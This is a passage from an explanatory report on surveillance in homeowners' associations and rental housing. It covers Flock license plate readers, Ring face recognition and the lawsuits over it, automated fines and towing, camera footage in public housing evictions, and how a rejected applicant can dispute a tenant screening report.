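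It is unclear from these accounts whether the searches included association cameras, but some quite possibly did. If an association shares its readers with the local police, and an officer searches every available camera for ICE, the search will include the association's cameras. If an association has never shared its data, its cameras should not be included, provided the settings work as Flock describes.

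In California, Flock has added filters that block searches mentioning immigration, but an officer could get past them by typing a vague or false reason. In August Flock announced a setting that lets a customer limit other agencies' searches to certain offenses, such as car theft. As of September private customers could not use it, though Flock promised it to them by the end of the year. Until a board has that setting, it can ask the local police to agree in writing not to search its cameras on behalf of immigration agencies, and to provide the search log as proof.

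### Misuse by people with access

The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* counts nearly 50 documented cases of police officers misusing Flock's network. Some used it to follow women they knew. In 2022 authorities arrested an officer from Kechi, Kansas, for tracking his estranged wife through Wichita's readers, and the police in Katy, Texas, said in 2026 that a former officer had tracked his ex-wife.

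The documented cases of misuse involve police officers, but that doesn't mean managers and directors behave better. A reporter would have more trouble finding a director who looked up a neighbor's car, because public records laws don't cover an association's search logs. Directors also know the people whose cars are in the system and can have personal reasons to look them up, such as a feud or an election.

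Flock responded to the police cases by announcing a package of changes on August 13. Police customers have to enter a case code for each search, except in emergencies, and use a tool that flags abnormal searches. The system will lock out a user whose activity looks suspicious until an administrator reviews it. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) reports a January 1 deadline for many of the changes. Langley says reviews prompted by the tool have already been linked to the arrests of several officers.

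The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its license plate readers, called the changes "window dressing" because police departments still choose their own retention period and audit themselves. The changes do even less for associations, because only one of the main safeguards, the required second login step, applies to an association's own users. The case codes and lockouts restrict police searches of an association's data but not searches by its own manager.

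### What state laws require

More than a dozen states have laws on this kind of technology, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026). Many of these laws mainly restrict the police. Virginia's 2025 law, for example, sets a 21-day retention period for police data, requires audits and limits the data's use to criminal investigations, according to Langley in an interview summarized by Rosa Del Mar (2026). In April 2026, Flock said that five states had passed plate reader laws, apparently meaning recently (Georgia CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026).

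Maine, Arkansas and New Hampshire prohibited private use of plate readers, according to an article by Ramsey that appears to date from about 2019. A board in one of those states should have a lawyer check the current law and its exceptions before talking to a vendor.

California allows private readers but regulates them. An association there has to secure the data, adopt a written usage and privacy policy and make it public, including on its website if it has one. According to Adams Stirling's *HOA License Plate Readers*, a guide from a law firm that advises associations, the policy has to cover:

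- the permitted purposes
- who may use the system, by job title, and what training they need
- how the association will monitor security and carry out audits
- when and how it may share or sell data
- who is responsible for the data
- how it will keep the data accurate and correct errors
- how long it will keep records, and how it decides when to destroy them

Under the statute, $2,500 is the minimum a court may award in damages to a person who sues over harm from a violation, though the firm describes it as a fine per violation. In *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts* (2026), a California appeals court let a customer sue a garage operator for failing to adopt and publish a policy. The trial court had dismissed the claim because it saw no harm. An association that installs cameras without adopting and publishing a policy could face claims from visitors as well as residents, and if 100 drivers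 each won $2,500, it would owe $250,000. Owners in California can inspect the policy and the vendor contract, but have no right to the images.

### What buyers learn, and the effect on home sales

Evidence about how license plate readers affect home sales is mostly anecdotal. One agent wrote on Reddit that a buyer canceled a showing after learning about an association's cameras. Greg Field, an agent in Phoenix, said that some buyers rule out subdivisions with readers, while retirees who leave for the summer love them. An agent in Naples, Florida, had never lost a sale over the readers, and one in Santa Fe said they are rarely a dealbreaker.

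National coverage has been more dramatic. Jacob (2026), in *HOA surveillance cameras secretly installed for 'neighborhood security' draw massive backlash*, writes that opposition is strong enough to ruin home sales. A LendingTree survey found that about 87 percent of Americans have at least some concerns about plate readers, according to Fox News' *Flock surveillance cameras can make or break a neighborhood for homebuyers* (2026). But people with concerns may still buy a house in a community with readers, and none of these accounts compares sale prices in similar communities with and without them. There is no good basis for a board to promise owners that cameras will raise their property values, or for opponents to say that cameras will lower them.

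No clear rule requires anyone to tell buyers about the cameras. Before the deadline for backing out of the purchase, a buyer who cares should therefore ask the association in writing whether it has license plate readers, how long it keeps the records and which agencies can search them.

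## Setting rules for doorbell cameras

An association can tell a buyer about its own license plate readers, but it may not know which residents have doorbell cameras. Anyone can buy one and install it in a few minutes, and it will record neighbors far more often than thieves. If 30 households do this, the building or street has a network of cameras that nobody voted for, each with its own owner and settings. The evidence that doorbell cameras reduce burglary is weak, so a board is mostly weighing some residents' convenience and sense of safety against other residents' privacy.

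### Corridors and front yards

A camera in an apartment corridor captures much more of the neighbors' lives than the same camera on a detached house. In 2022 Biometric Update reported that Amazon's Ring doorbells recorded movement up to 25 feet away across a 155-degree angle. Some models could reportedly pick up sound from 20 feet. Ring's help page *Familiar Faces* gives the range of its face recognition as 9 to 13 feet on sharper cameras and about 6 feet on older ones. The table applies these ranges to two illustrative homes.

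| What the camera picks up | Corridor 5 feet wide | House 30 feet from the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizable faces, 6 to 13 feet | Everyone who walks past, and whoever opens the door opposite | People who come up to the door |
| Movement, up to 25 feet | Comings and goings at several neighbors' doors | Visitors and part of the yard |
| Sound, reportedly 20 feet | Conversations in the corridor, and perhaps in the apartment opposite when its door is open | Conversations on the porch |

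Someone who lives opposite a doorbell camera in a shared corridor can't avoid it. If they go out twice a day, they pass it four times, and Ring customers can keep video for up to 180 days, so the camera's owner could hold about 720 clips of them. Residents of townhouses with adjoining front doors have much the same problem.

### Cloud storage and police requests

A doorbell's clips are usually stored on the maker's servers, so the maker's staff may be able to watch them. In 2023 Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission lawsuit claiming that its cameras had let workers and hackers spy on users, according to *Ring reintroduces video sharing with police*. The case concerned past practices and does not show that staff can still do this. Owners can prevent Ring from viewing their video by turning on end-to-end encryption.

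The police can ask Ring owners for video through a tool called Community Requests. Ring discontinued an earlier version in January 2024. According to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*, a local police or fire department now posts a request in Ring's Neighbors app with a map, a time period and an investigation code. Ring owners inside the mapped area get a notification and can send clips within 60 days or ignore the request. The department cannot see who declined.

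An owner who responds to a police request sends their home address and email along with the video, and cannot take the video back. The video goes to an evidence system run by Axon, a police technology company, and the police department controls access to it. Federal immigration agents can't post requests, but a local department could give them video it already has. The neighbors in the clip have no say. The police don't need a warrant for the video, just as they don't need one for license plate records that an association hands over.

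Requests for footage sometimes produce useful evidence. According to Ring (2026), seven residents sent the Providence police 168 videos after a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, and one of the videos identified a key witness.

In October 2025, Ring and Flock Safety announced a plan to connect Flock to Community Requests. They canceled it on February 12, 2026, before it launched, so no customer's video went to Flock. Ring said it canceled because of the time and resources the work would take. The cancellation came days after a backlash against Ring's Super Bowl advertisement, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a bad idea* (2026).

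### Searching across neighbors' cameras

The advertisement promoted Search Party, a feature for finding lost dogs. When someone reports a missing dog in the Ring app, software automatically checks recordings from participating outdoor cameras nearby for a similar dog, according to Amazon. If it finds one, it alerts the camera's owner, who decides whether to share the clip. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner extends it. Search Party also checks for smoke and flames when a wildfire is nearby.

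Consumer Reports notes that Search Party is on by default, so most cameras in a neighborhood probably take part without any resident having chosen it. It works on all Ring doorbells, including any in a corridor. Owners can turn it off in the app's Control Center.

Many viewers worried that a system able to find a dog could also find a person. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had asked Ring whether it could identify every camera that had detected a particular face if the police compelled it to. Ring (2025) answered "No." That answer applied to the system at the time, and a software update could change the system without any resident touching a camera.

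### Face recognition and Amazon's answers to the Senate

Ring began offering its face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, in December 2025. It is off by default. Once an owner turns it on, the camera adds each face it captures clearly to a cloud library that holds up to 50 people. The owner can name a face, so that the next alert reads "Chris at Front Door", and can filter past recordings by person. In an apartment corridor, a resident can use the filter to find every stored clip of the neighbor across the hall.

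Ring deletes an unnamed face after 30 days if the camera does not recognize it again. This works for a delivery driver who comes once, but a neighbor who walks past every day keeps restarting the 30 days, so Ring never deletes their face. An owner can delete the neighbor's profile by hand, but the camera will create a new one the next time the neighbor appears.

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Amazon to abandon the feature before it launched. In his letter of October 31, Markey (2025) objected that owners could opt in but the people they recorded could not opt out, and asked how Ring would get consent from passersby, delivery workers and guests.

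Amazon (2025) replied on November 21 that customers agree to follow the law and that the app reminds them they may need consent. In practice, the resident who turns on the feature is responsible for asking everyone who comes to the door for consent. Anyone else who wants a recording deleted has to contact the camera's owner, so a tenant who passes six cameras on the way to the elevator would have to make six requests.

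Some of Amazon's other answers were more reassuring. It said that Ring does not use customers' face data to train its software unless participants have expressly agreed, and that it cannot give police a live view. Ring normally notifies the account owner before complying with a legal demand, though Amazon did not mention notifying the people in the video. It tests the software on different demographic groups but does not publish the results.

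Markey (2026) wrote again on February 11, after the Super Bowl, and called on Amazon to discontinue the feature immediately. He said owners could keep face data indefinitely. That is close to correct for named faces, which are stored until the owner deletes them or the cameras recognize nobody at all for 180 days. Amazon has kept the feature and since launched it in the UK.

### The lawsuits over scanned faces

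On June 1, 2026, Charles Sigwalt of Virginia sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington State. *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) alleges that Ring cameras scanned his face without his consent when he visited friends and relatives. The complaint proposes a nationwide class of everyone whose face data Ring's face-scanning feature collected. The claims include intrusion upon seclusion, negligence, unjust enrichment and violations of several Virginia statutes.

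The complaint points out that Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of their laws, and argues that the company could have protected people elsewhere too. Amazon could answer that other places have no such laws. The complaint also relies on Virginia's consumer data law, which does not allow private lawsuits, and it does not give a specific house or date for any scan of Sigwalt.

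Prenon (2026), in *Amazon's Ring Doorbell Hit With $5 Million Lawsuit Over Facial Recognition Feature*, reported that Amazon had no comment. The $5 million in that headline is the threshold for bringing this kind of class action in federal court, not the amount the plaintiffs are seeking. The case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon.com*, and the plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint, according to their law firm, Hagens Berman.

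Google faces similar claims over its Nest cameras. A court has combined three suits into one, with an amended complaint due on October 19, 2026 (Levine, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, 2026). Nest cameras can also use body size and clothing color to help identify someone whose face is hidden (Baird Holm, *Doorbell Cameras in Court*, 2026), so looking away from the lens may not prevent identification.

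All these suits are against the manufacturers. A win for the plaintiffs would not help a resident whose neighbor's camera only records video of the corridor.

### Suing a neighbor in Europe and the United States

European data protection law exempts "purely personal or household activity", but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Ryneš* (2014) that a home camera falls outside this exemption if it films a public space, even partly. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had put up a camera under his eaves after repeated attacks on his family and windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and it helped the police identify two suspects. Ryneš had to comply with data protection law, under which his interest in protecting his home still counted, but the court did not say he had to take the camera down.

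Mary Fairhurst used the British version of these rules against her neighbor Jon Woodard, who had installed a Ring doorbell and other cameras after an attempted car theft. In *Fairhurst v. Woodard* (2021), a county court judge in Oxford found the doorbell's video acceptable because it caught Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past. But the judge found that a camera overlooking a shared driveway area was unjustified and that the devices recorded sound from much farther away than preventing crime required. Fairhurst also won her harassment claim, partly because Woodard had misled her about what the cameras did, but lost her nuisance claim. The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that recording sound can be harder to justify than recording video.

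An American neighbor could not normally bring the same data protection claim, because the United States has no general federal data protection law and state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses. A neighbor can sue for intrusion upon seclusion, but must show that the intrusion would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. A camera aimed at a bedroom window might meet that test, but one that records people walking down a corridor probably would not. New York lets residents sue over a neighbor's camera that films their backyard, but only if the neighbor installed it to harass, annoy, alarm or threaten someone.

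Illinois is the main exception for face data, because its biometric privacy act covers individuals as well as companies. In August 2022 a federal judge allowed a woman to proceed with an Illinois claim that Ring's doorbells had captured her face (White and Edwards, 2022). Ring said at the time that none of its products had face recognition, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells*.

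In other states, a neighbor has a better argument against a doorbell's audio recording than against its video. Federal law generally prohibits secretly recording a private conversation unless at least one participant consents, and about a dozen states require everyone's consent. If a doorbell records two neighbors talking while its owner is at work, nobody in the conversation has consented. The owner can still argue that people talking in a shared corridor don't expect privacy.

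### A ban, conditions or shared cameras

Since lawsuits between neighbors are uncertain and expensive, most American residents will depend on what their board or landlord allows. A condo board can usually regulate corridor cameras, because the corridor and often the outside of each front door are common property. A homeowners' association has less control over a detached house. Under a 2021 Texas law, most associations cannot prevent owners from installing security cameras on their own property. The law does not cover condominiums, and it's less clear whether an association could still restrict sound recording or face recognition.

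A complete ban is the easiest rule to enforce, because anyone can see whether a door has a camera. But it takes away a device that many residents value, and an owner can get around it with a peephole camera.

Shared cameras would put all the recordings under one policy, with one deletion period and one log of who has watched them. However, the board or manager would then hold a record of every resident's movements, which is more than any single doorbell owner has. Shared cameras also would not show residents who is knocking at their door.

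For corridors, the best choice is probably to permit doorbells on these conditions:

- Motion detection stays off, so the camera records only when somebody presses the button.
- Sound recording stays off. On some models this may also stop the owner from talking to visitors through the doorbell.
- Face recognition stays off, whatever the maker calls it. Blink's *AI Feature* describes a library almost identical to Ring's under the name Known Faces, so a rule that mentioned only Familiar Faces would miss it.
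- The owner deletes recordings within two weeks unless there has been an incident.

Banning motion detection protects neighbors the most because the camera no longer records them when they walk past. For a detached house, a board could allow motion detection and require only that the camera not point into a neighbor's windows or yard. Many cameras let the owner black out part of the picture.

The board can't see these settings from the corridor. It can ask an owner to show them after a complaint, but the owner could change them back afterward. On Ring cameras, Familiar Faces does not work with end-to-end encryption, so a board could require encryption instead and have only one setting to check. Owners with existing cameras should get a month or two to comply, and the rule should also apply to directors' doorbells.

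### Disability and domestic violence

The Fair Housing Act's duty to accommodate disabilities also applies to camera rules. A resident who can't easily reach the door may need to see and speak to visitors, which would justify allowing live sound. Someone with memory loss might need the camera to announce who is there. If the disability or the need isn't obvious, the board can ask for confirmation, but it does not need medical records. The exception should cover only what the resident needs, and a resident who needs live sound may not need to record it.

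A camera can also help someone who has left an abusive partner by alerting them when the abuser is outside and recording violations of a protective order. Many states give victims a right to have their locks changed, but those laws generally don't mention cameras, so the board has to write the exception itself. The exception should let the resident install a camera with motion detection immediately, without a hearing, and tell one manager in confidence. The minutes should not reveal the reason.

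Like a smart lock, a doorbell camera can help an abuser who controls its account. Only the account owner can manage Familiar Faces, so a partner who set up the doorbell could get an alert naming each friend who visits, even after moving out. Someone with a shared login may be unable to turn off the camera, and turning it off could alert the partner. Someone in this position should plan the change with a domestic violence advocate, then replace the camera or have the maker move it to a new account.

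## Turning camera evidence into fines, towing and eviction

A recording of someone in a corridor or at a gate usually does little harm until somebody uses it to punish them. Although the cameras were often bought to prevent crime, some associations now fine drivers using speed cameras, landlords have cars towed because a plate is missing from a list, and public housing agencies bring footage to eviction hearings.

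### From detection to penalty

A speeding fine inside an association typically goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A car passes at 39 mph | Measure the speed and photograph the plate |
| Rule match | The limit is 25 mph | Compare the reading with the limit the board entered |
| Lookup | The plate belongs to a household | Search a list of residents, guests and vendors |
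| Review | A manager approves or rejects the violation | Display the photos |
| Notice | A letter describes the violation and offers a hearing | Write and send the letter |
| Time to correct | The owner can fix some violations and avoid a fine | Track the deadline and send reminders |
| Hearing | A committee listens to the owner | Put the photos and dates in one file |
| Penalty | The owner owes a fine, which can sometimes become a lien on the home | Look up the amount in a schedule |

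Towing skips most of these steps, and an eviction adds a court case.

The vendor Traffic Logix says more than 400 homeowners' associations have its speed cameras, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *HOA or Big Brother?* (2025). Proptia's *Neighborhood Speed Monitoring and Enforcement* advertises software that looks up the plates speed cameras photograph, prompts a manager to approve or reject each violation, and then sends the notice.

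For other rules, software mostly does the paperwork. HOALife's *The Complete Guide to HOA Violations Automation* (2026) describes a product that reads an association's covenants, builds a list of possible violations, drafts notices and tracks deadlines. A person still inspects the homes and takes the photographs.

If the software misreads a rule in the governing documents, the mistake would affect every notice issued under that rule. The software also has to account for state law. Florida, for example, prohibits associations from fining anyone for a trash can left at the curb within 24 hours of the collection time, whatever the documents say, according to the Florida Senate's *Obligations of members; remedies at law or in equity* (2024).

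There is much less evidence that associations use cameras to detect violations such as long grass automatically. Iveda's *Smart Community Management for HOAs* advertises "automating enforcement" with an association's existing cameras. In the article that GAAR republished, Mike Schwab says some associations are starting to do this, but he names none. Fenger's *System and Method for Multi-Parcel HOA Covenant Violation Detection from Spherical Imagery* describes a design that uses a single language model prompt to identify the lot in a street image and apply the rules to it. The design has been published but is not a product. If the model misplaced the property line, the violation notice would go to the house next door.

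### What a reviewer has to catch

Suppose a speed camera records 10,000 passes a week, 200 of them by speeding cars. Suppose also that it flags 190 of those 200 and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 9,800, or 49. If every flag becomes a notice, 49 of the 239 notices are wrong, about one in five.

If the camera slows people down, a larger share of its notices will be wrong. Proptia says one association reported 91 percent fewer speeders. In the example, that would leave 18 speeders a week. The camera would catch about 17 of them and still wrongly flag about 50 careful drivers. Three-quarters of the notices would then be wrong, so a board should check the error rate again a few months after installation.

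A reviewer can compare the plate in the photo with the number the software read, and the car with the make and color on the resident list. If two cars are in the picture, the reviewer has to decide which one was speeding. To confirm the speed, the reviewer needs at least two timed photos, which show how far the car moved. In half a second, a car going 39 mph travels about 29 feet and a car going 25 mph about 18. Proptia lets the association choose how many images to save for each incident.

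If the photos reveal 40 of the 49 errors and the reviewer catches 36 of those, 13 wrong notices will remain among 203, or about 6 percent. At one large Florida association, issuing speeding violations took 20 hours of staff time a week, according to Campbell Property Management. In the example, 20 hours would allow five minutes to review each flag. A manager who set aside half an hour a week would have less than eight seconds for each.

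### Laurel Oak's speeding tickets

Laurel Oak is a gated golf community of 406 homes in Sarasota County, Florida. In February 2025, one of its cameras recorded a Toyota going 39 mph where the limit was 25. Within a month, the association had mailed a demand for $125. Its speeding fines range from $75 to $200, with the highest for 41 mph or more. The sheriff's office told Suncoast Searchlight that such fines are a civil matter between the association and the vehicle's owner.

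Whether the larger fines are valid depends on Laurel Oak's governing documents. Suncoast Searchlight reported that Florida law caps fines at $100 per violation, and Hyman (2025) questioned the fines for the same reason in *Use of Cameras by HOAs to Catch Speeders is Growing Fast*. But the statute applies the cap "unless otherwise provided in the governing documents". Joseph Adams, an association lawyer like Hyman, confirms that a homeowners' association's documents can allow higher fines. He adds in *Fining Procedure Discussed* that Florida condo boards have no such exception.

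An owner with a $200 ticket should therefore ask which provision authorizes the amount. If none does, the fine is $100 too high. If the amount appears only in a schedule the board adopted, the owner could argue that a board can't raise its own limit.

The association must also give at least 14 days' written notice of the right to a hearing before a committee of three or more people, none of whom may be directors, officers, employees or their close relatives. Suncoast Searchlight describes Laurel Oak's committee as "a homeowner's board". If that means the association's directors, the hearings do not satisfy the statute. The committee can only approve or reject a fine, so it can't reduce a $200 fine to $50.

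Florida also prohibits a fine if the owner corrects the violation before the hearing. An owner can mow an overgrown lawn by then, but it is unclear how the rule applies to speeding, which has already ended when the letter arrives.

The Florida Condo & HOA Law Blog (2019) points out that visitors are harder to fine than residents. A delivery driver, for example, has no home in the community and never agreed to its rules. If an owner's guest speeds, the statute's wording appears to let the association fine the owner.

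An unpaid ticket puts no points on a driver's license and does not affect insurance rates. The possible consequences in Florida are mostly for owners:

- A fine of less than $1,000 can't become a lien, so a single $200 ticket can't put a home at risk.
- Once a fine is more than 90 days overdue, the association can suspend the owner's vote and use of shared facilities, such as the pool, without a hearing. An owner who refuses to pay on principle could lose the vote needed to replace the board.
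- The association can't stop an owner or tenant from driving in, walking in or parking at home. It may be able to keep a visitor's car out.
- Either side can end up in court, where the loser pays the winner's reasonable legal fees. These could be many times the fine.

Boards have a reason to act on speeding, because a victim might sue an association that knew about the problem and did nothing. Hyman suggests considering signs, speed bumps and traffic circles, and sending warning letters for first violations. An association can also ask the police to enforce the limit on its private roads. Cardinal reports in *Speeding enforcement in gated communities requires HOA permission* that the police on Longboat Key, near Sarasota, will do so under a written agreement.

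### Caps on fines

Florida's 2026 legislative session ended without significant changes to the association statutes, according to Adams (2026) in *Review of the Outcome of the 2026 Legislative Session*. The state House had passed a bill that would have created court programs for association disputes, Jacksonville Today reported in *Florida House passes reforms on homeowners associations* (2026).

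California went further on June 30, 2025, when it generally capped associations' fines at $100 per violation, or at the amount in an association's own schedule if that is lower, according to Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *HOA Fines Capped at $100*. LAist's *New California law restricts HOA fines to $100 per violation* reports that the law also prohibits late fees and interest on these fines.

According to Haight Brown & Bonesteel, the cap does not apply to a violation that "may result" in harm to health or safety, whether in the common area or on a neighbor's property. The board has to explain the danger in a written finding at an open meeting. In Action Property Management's *Understanding AB 130*, association lawyer Tinnelly emphasizes the word "may" and says a potential danger is enough. A California board could probably use this exception for speeding but would have trouble using it for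 a trash can.

A cap on each fine also doesn't limit how many violations a camera finds.

### Towing by license plate

Towing is harsher than a fine in one respect, because the resident has to pay before anyone hears an explanation. FOX 4's *North Texas woman upset after her car was towed from apartment spot* describes a retired tenant who had lived in her complex for 15 years and rented a covered space for $15 a month. When a new parking company made residents register online, she typed one digit of her plate wrong. A tow truck took her car from her own space, and getting it back cost $351. The manager refused to help because the tenant had made the mistake.

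Software could prevent most such tows by checking whether a plate nearly matches a registered one. If plates had three letters and four digits assigned at random and a complex had 300 registered cars, an unregistered car would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of having a plate that differed from a registered one by a single character. A landlord could tell the towing company not to tow a near match until the office has checked it, and almost no unauthorized cars would benefit.

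Some companies have little reason to make that change. In Mesquite, Texas, Capital Tow ran the website where visitors to one complex had to register their cars, and it also towed the cars that weren't registered. It towed one visitor's car at 10:23, and the registration went through at 10:25. The judge told FOX 4 that the tow may not have been fair but was not illegal. The complex's owner said residents now have more parking near their buildings, and the tenant whose friend's car was towed agreed.

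The manager of another registration site was also president of the company that owned the impound lot, according to FOX 4's *Apartment Towing Troubles*. No one has published a count of tows caused by typing errors. But a member of the Texas licensing department's advisory board said it was seeing "a lot more towing" because of electronic visitor programs, according to FOX 4's *Texas licensing department to discuss car towing practices at apartment complexes*.

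Connecticut now requires evidence for each tow. Under a law that took effect in October 2025, the landlord or an authorized agent has to sign a form giving the reason, and the towing company has to take at least two photos before it hooks up the car. If the company can't produce a photo showing the reason for the tow, a court presumes that the tow was unlawful unless the company proves otherwise. A resident whose parking permit has expired gets 72 hours' notice. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Reforming the Motor Vehicle Towing Statutes* (2025), which describes these rules, also notes that a landlord can authorize the towing company to sign the form for parking violations listed in their contract. That makes the signature a weaker check, because the company earns money from the tow.

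Some companies have ignored the new law, according to an investigation by the Connecticut Mirror and ProPublica. At Sunset Ridge, a New Haven complex where tenants had formed a union, companies towed 64 cars in the five months after the law took effect, compared with 146 in the previous three full years on record, or about three times the earlier monthly rate. Union members suspect retaliation. The owner did not respond to reporters.

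### Cameras and eviction in public housing

*Eyes on the poor* (MacMillan, 2023), a Washington Post investigation, found that public housing agencies were using cameras to help evict tenants, sometimes for minor violations. The newspaper heard from 60 agencies that had received federal security grants. No data exist on how often they use footage in evictions.

In Steubenville, Ohio, the agency showed a judge footage of a man spitting in a hallway and a woman taking a cart out of the laundry room. The agency said other factors contributed to both cases. MacMillan later told Desjardins and Corkery that the woman was not evicted for the cart alone (*How surveillance cameras are being used to punish public housing residents*). Another Steubenville tenant, Melanie Otis, who has vision loss, faced eviction after a camera caught her lending her key fob to a friend who was bringing groceries. The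 agency let her stay once she explained.

The New Bedford agency in Massachusetts investigated Tania Acabou, a mother of two, because it suspected that her ex-husband was living with her, which would have broken a limit of 21 overnight visits a year. Staff placed a digital marker next to her front door in the video software, which then retrieved all footage of movement near it. Acabou's manager suspected that he was leaving by the back door, so she pointed a portable camera at that door too.

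Acabou said that her ex-husband lived elsewhere and looked after the children while she worked days and studied at night. Video of a door can't easily settle this kind of dispute, because a father who arrives before breakfast and leaves after bedtime may pass the camera as often as one who lives there. Acabou agreed to move out to avoid an eviction on her record, and her new apartment is smaller and costs more.

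Footage can also affect a case when the tenant never sees it. Gavin Bates, a legal aid lawyer in New Bedford, said that when footage exists, it often shows a violation of some kind. But tenants without lawyers may take the agency's word that footage exists and make bad decisions. The agency's security director said the agency gives the court any video that exists.

Officials in Richmond, Virginia, said that new cameras had helped solve 10 of 14 public housing homicides in a year. Some residents wanted more cameras. Others told MacMillan that when they asked for footage of a stolen package or a damaged car, the agency said it was unavailable or that they couldn't use it for that purpose.

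HUD told the newspaper that it had never intended its security grants to pay for punishing lease violations, but that using them this way did not break the grant terms. After seeing the newspaper's evidence, HUD announced a ban on buying face recognition with future grants. The ban would probably not have helped the tenants above, because MacMillan does not report that face recognition played a part in their cases, and New Bedford bought its cameras from its ordinary budget. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023) wrote to HUD about the investigation that May. HUD has since promised written guidance, but it concerns face recognition and so may not cover ordinary footage either.

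Advocates and legislators have mostly proposed either banning the technology in public housing or regulating it more, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Agencies can also limit their own use of cameras. Housing officials in Charlottesville, Virginia, met residents before installing cameras, learned that they disliked the idea of staff watching for lease violations, and pledged not to use the cameras for that. A less strict policy might allow footage in eviction cases only for violence, drug dealing or serious damage, and require the agency to give the tenant a copy of the footage before asking them to sign anything.

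### Enforcing every minor rule

The best argument for automated enforcement is that relying on complaints is unfair. A neighbor with a grudge may report one household's trash can and ignore everyone else's, while a camera flags them all. HOALife claims that this consistency stops owners from feeling targeted, but it offers no data. Automation also spares a manager from taking sides in a feud.

But people wrote many of these rules, and set the fines, assuming that nobody would enforce them every time. Suppose each household in a 300-home association leaves its trash can out too long once every five weeks. That makes 3,120 violations a year. If neighbors report 50 of them and the board fines each one $100, owners pay $5,000. If cameras catch every violation, owners owe $312,000, or more than $1,000 per household, even though nobody has behaved worse. To collect the same $5,000, the board would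 have to cut the fine to about $1.60. Residents would soon start bringing in their cans earlier, but $100 would still be far too high a fine for a system that catches every violation.

A board should reconsider its rules before automating their enforcement. It could drop the ones it doesn't want enforced every time, lower the fines for the rest and send a reminder before the first fine. Residents may object even to accurate enforcement. In San Jose, drone inspections led owners to seek their board's recall.

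Software checks consistently only for the violations the board tells it to look for. Cameras are more likely to record an overgrown lawn than a landlord's failure to fix the heating. People still choose which rules to automate, where to put the cameras and which flags to dismiss.

Money can influence those choices. Traffic Logix says on its website that fines can "generate revenue to fund other HOA programs", according to Suncoast Searchlight. A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly proposed to stop associations from paying managers according to the fines they collect. Any board can write the same rule into its management contract, which is especially important if the manager reviews the flags.

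### Selective enforcement as a defense

An owner can challenge a fine by arguing selective enforcement, meaning that the board knowingly let other people break the same rule. The Florida Supreme Court accepted this argument in *White Egret Condominium v. Franklin* (1979), where a condo association had tried to enforce a ban on young children against one family while other young children lived in the complex. (Fair housing law would now prohibit most such bans.) If the board's enforcement differs by race, religion or disability, the owner may also have a claim under the Fair Housing Act.

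An owner who accuses the board of selective enforcement usually has to show that it knew about similar violations by others. Automated systems make this easier to prove because they record each violation they detect. If a camera flagged 40 cars for the same speed and the manager dismissed only the directors' tickets, the log would show it. The same log can protect a board that treated everyone alike, so the association should keep a record of each dismissed flag and the reason, even after it deletes the photos.

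The defense can also apply to a rule that nobody has enforced for years. Kristy Kaik, who lives in New Haven public housing, told the Connecticut Mirror and ProPublica that her complex had not enforced its parking sticker rule for more than a decade before a company towed her son's car over it. A board can often revive an unenforced rule, but it should first tell everyone when enforcement will begin and overlook violations before that date.

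The location of a camera can also make enforcement uneven. If a community has two entrances and a speed camera at only one, residents who use only the other will never get a ticket. A court would probably accept this if the board chose the entrance with the most speeding and recorded its reasons. It might be less willing to accept the location if the board had put the camera on the street of an owner who was suing the board.

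## Contesting a decision as an individual resident

Most challenges to an automated decision depend on getting evidence in time. Rejected applicants have the clearest federal rights but the least time to use them. Owners can often get a hearing, and an owner who suspects selective enforcement needs to request the association's log of dismissed flags beforehand. A tenant who objects to a new entry system may have only the lease to rely on.

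### A rejected applicant

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers most of the steps.

| Step | What federal law guarantees | Deadline | Cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the adverse action notice | The screening company's name and contact details, and a statement of the applicant's rights | None stated | Free | The landlord sends no notice |
| Request the file | Its contents and their sources, but not risk scores | 60 days from the notice for a free copy | Free | The company can't confirm the applicant's identity |
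| Dispute errors | A reinvestigation, and deletion of anything wrong or unverifiable | The company has 30 days, sometimes 45 | Free | The company checks the same bad record and confirms it |
| Ask the landlord to reconsider | Nothing, except where disability or discrimination is involved | The same day, if possible | Sometimes a second application fee | Somebody else has the apartment |
| Complain to an agency | HUD must investigate a fair housing complaint | One year for HUD | Free | The answer comes months later |

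In the adverse action notice, the landlord must state that the screening company did not make the decision and can't explain it. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't require the landlord to name the record that led to the decision. Unlike employers, landlords can reject an applicant over a report without showing it to them first. Most federal courts have held that an applicant can't sue a landlord for failing to send the notice, which leaves enforcement to government agencies. Someone who receives no notice can ask the landlord in writing which company supplied the report.

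Asking the landlord is often the quickest way to see the report. Under the FCRA, a screening company can't prohibit a landlord from showing a report to an applicant who was rejected because of it. The applicant should still request the full file from the screening company and include proof of identity and past addresses. Anyone acting for a relative should first ask what proof of authority the company accepts, because the Arroyo family spent months on that question.

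A good dispute identifies the entry, explains what is wrong and includes the court record, such as a docket showing a dismissal. Sending everything at once is best, because new material sent during the 30 days can give the company another 15 days. If the court record is itself wrong, the applicant has to get the court to correct it. After a correction, the applicant can have the company send the new version to any landlord who received the old one in the previous six months.

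If the company refuses to fix the error, the applicant can add a short statement to the file or sue, generally within two years of discovering the violation.

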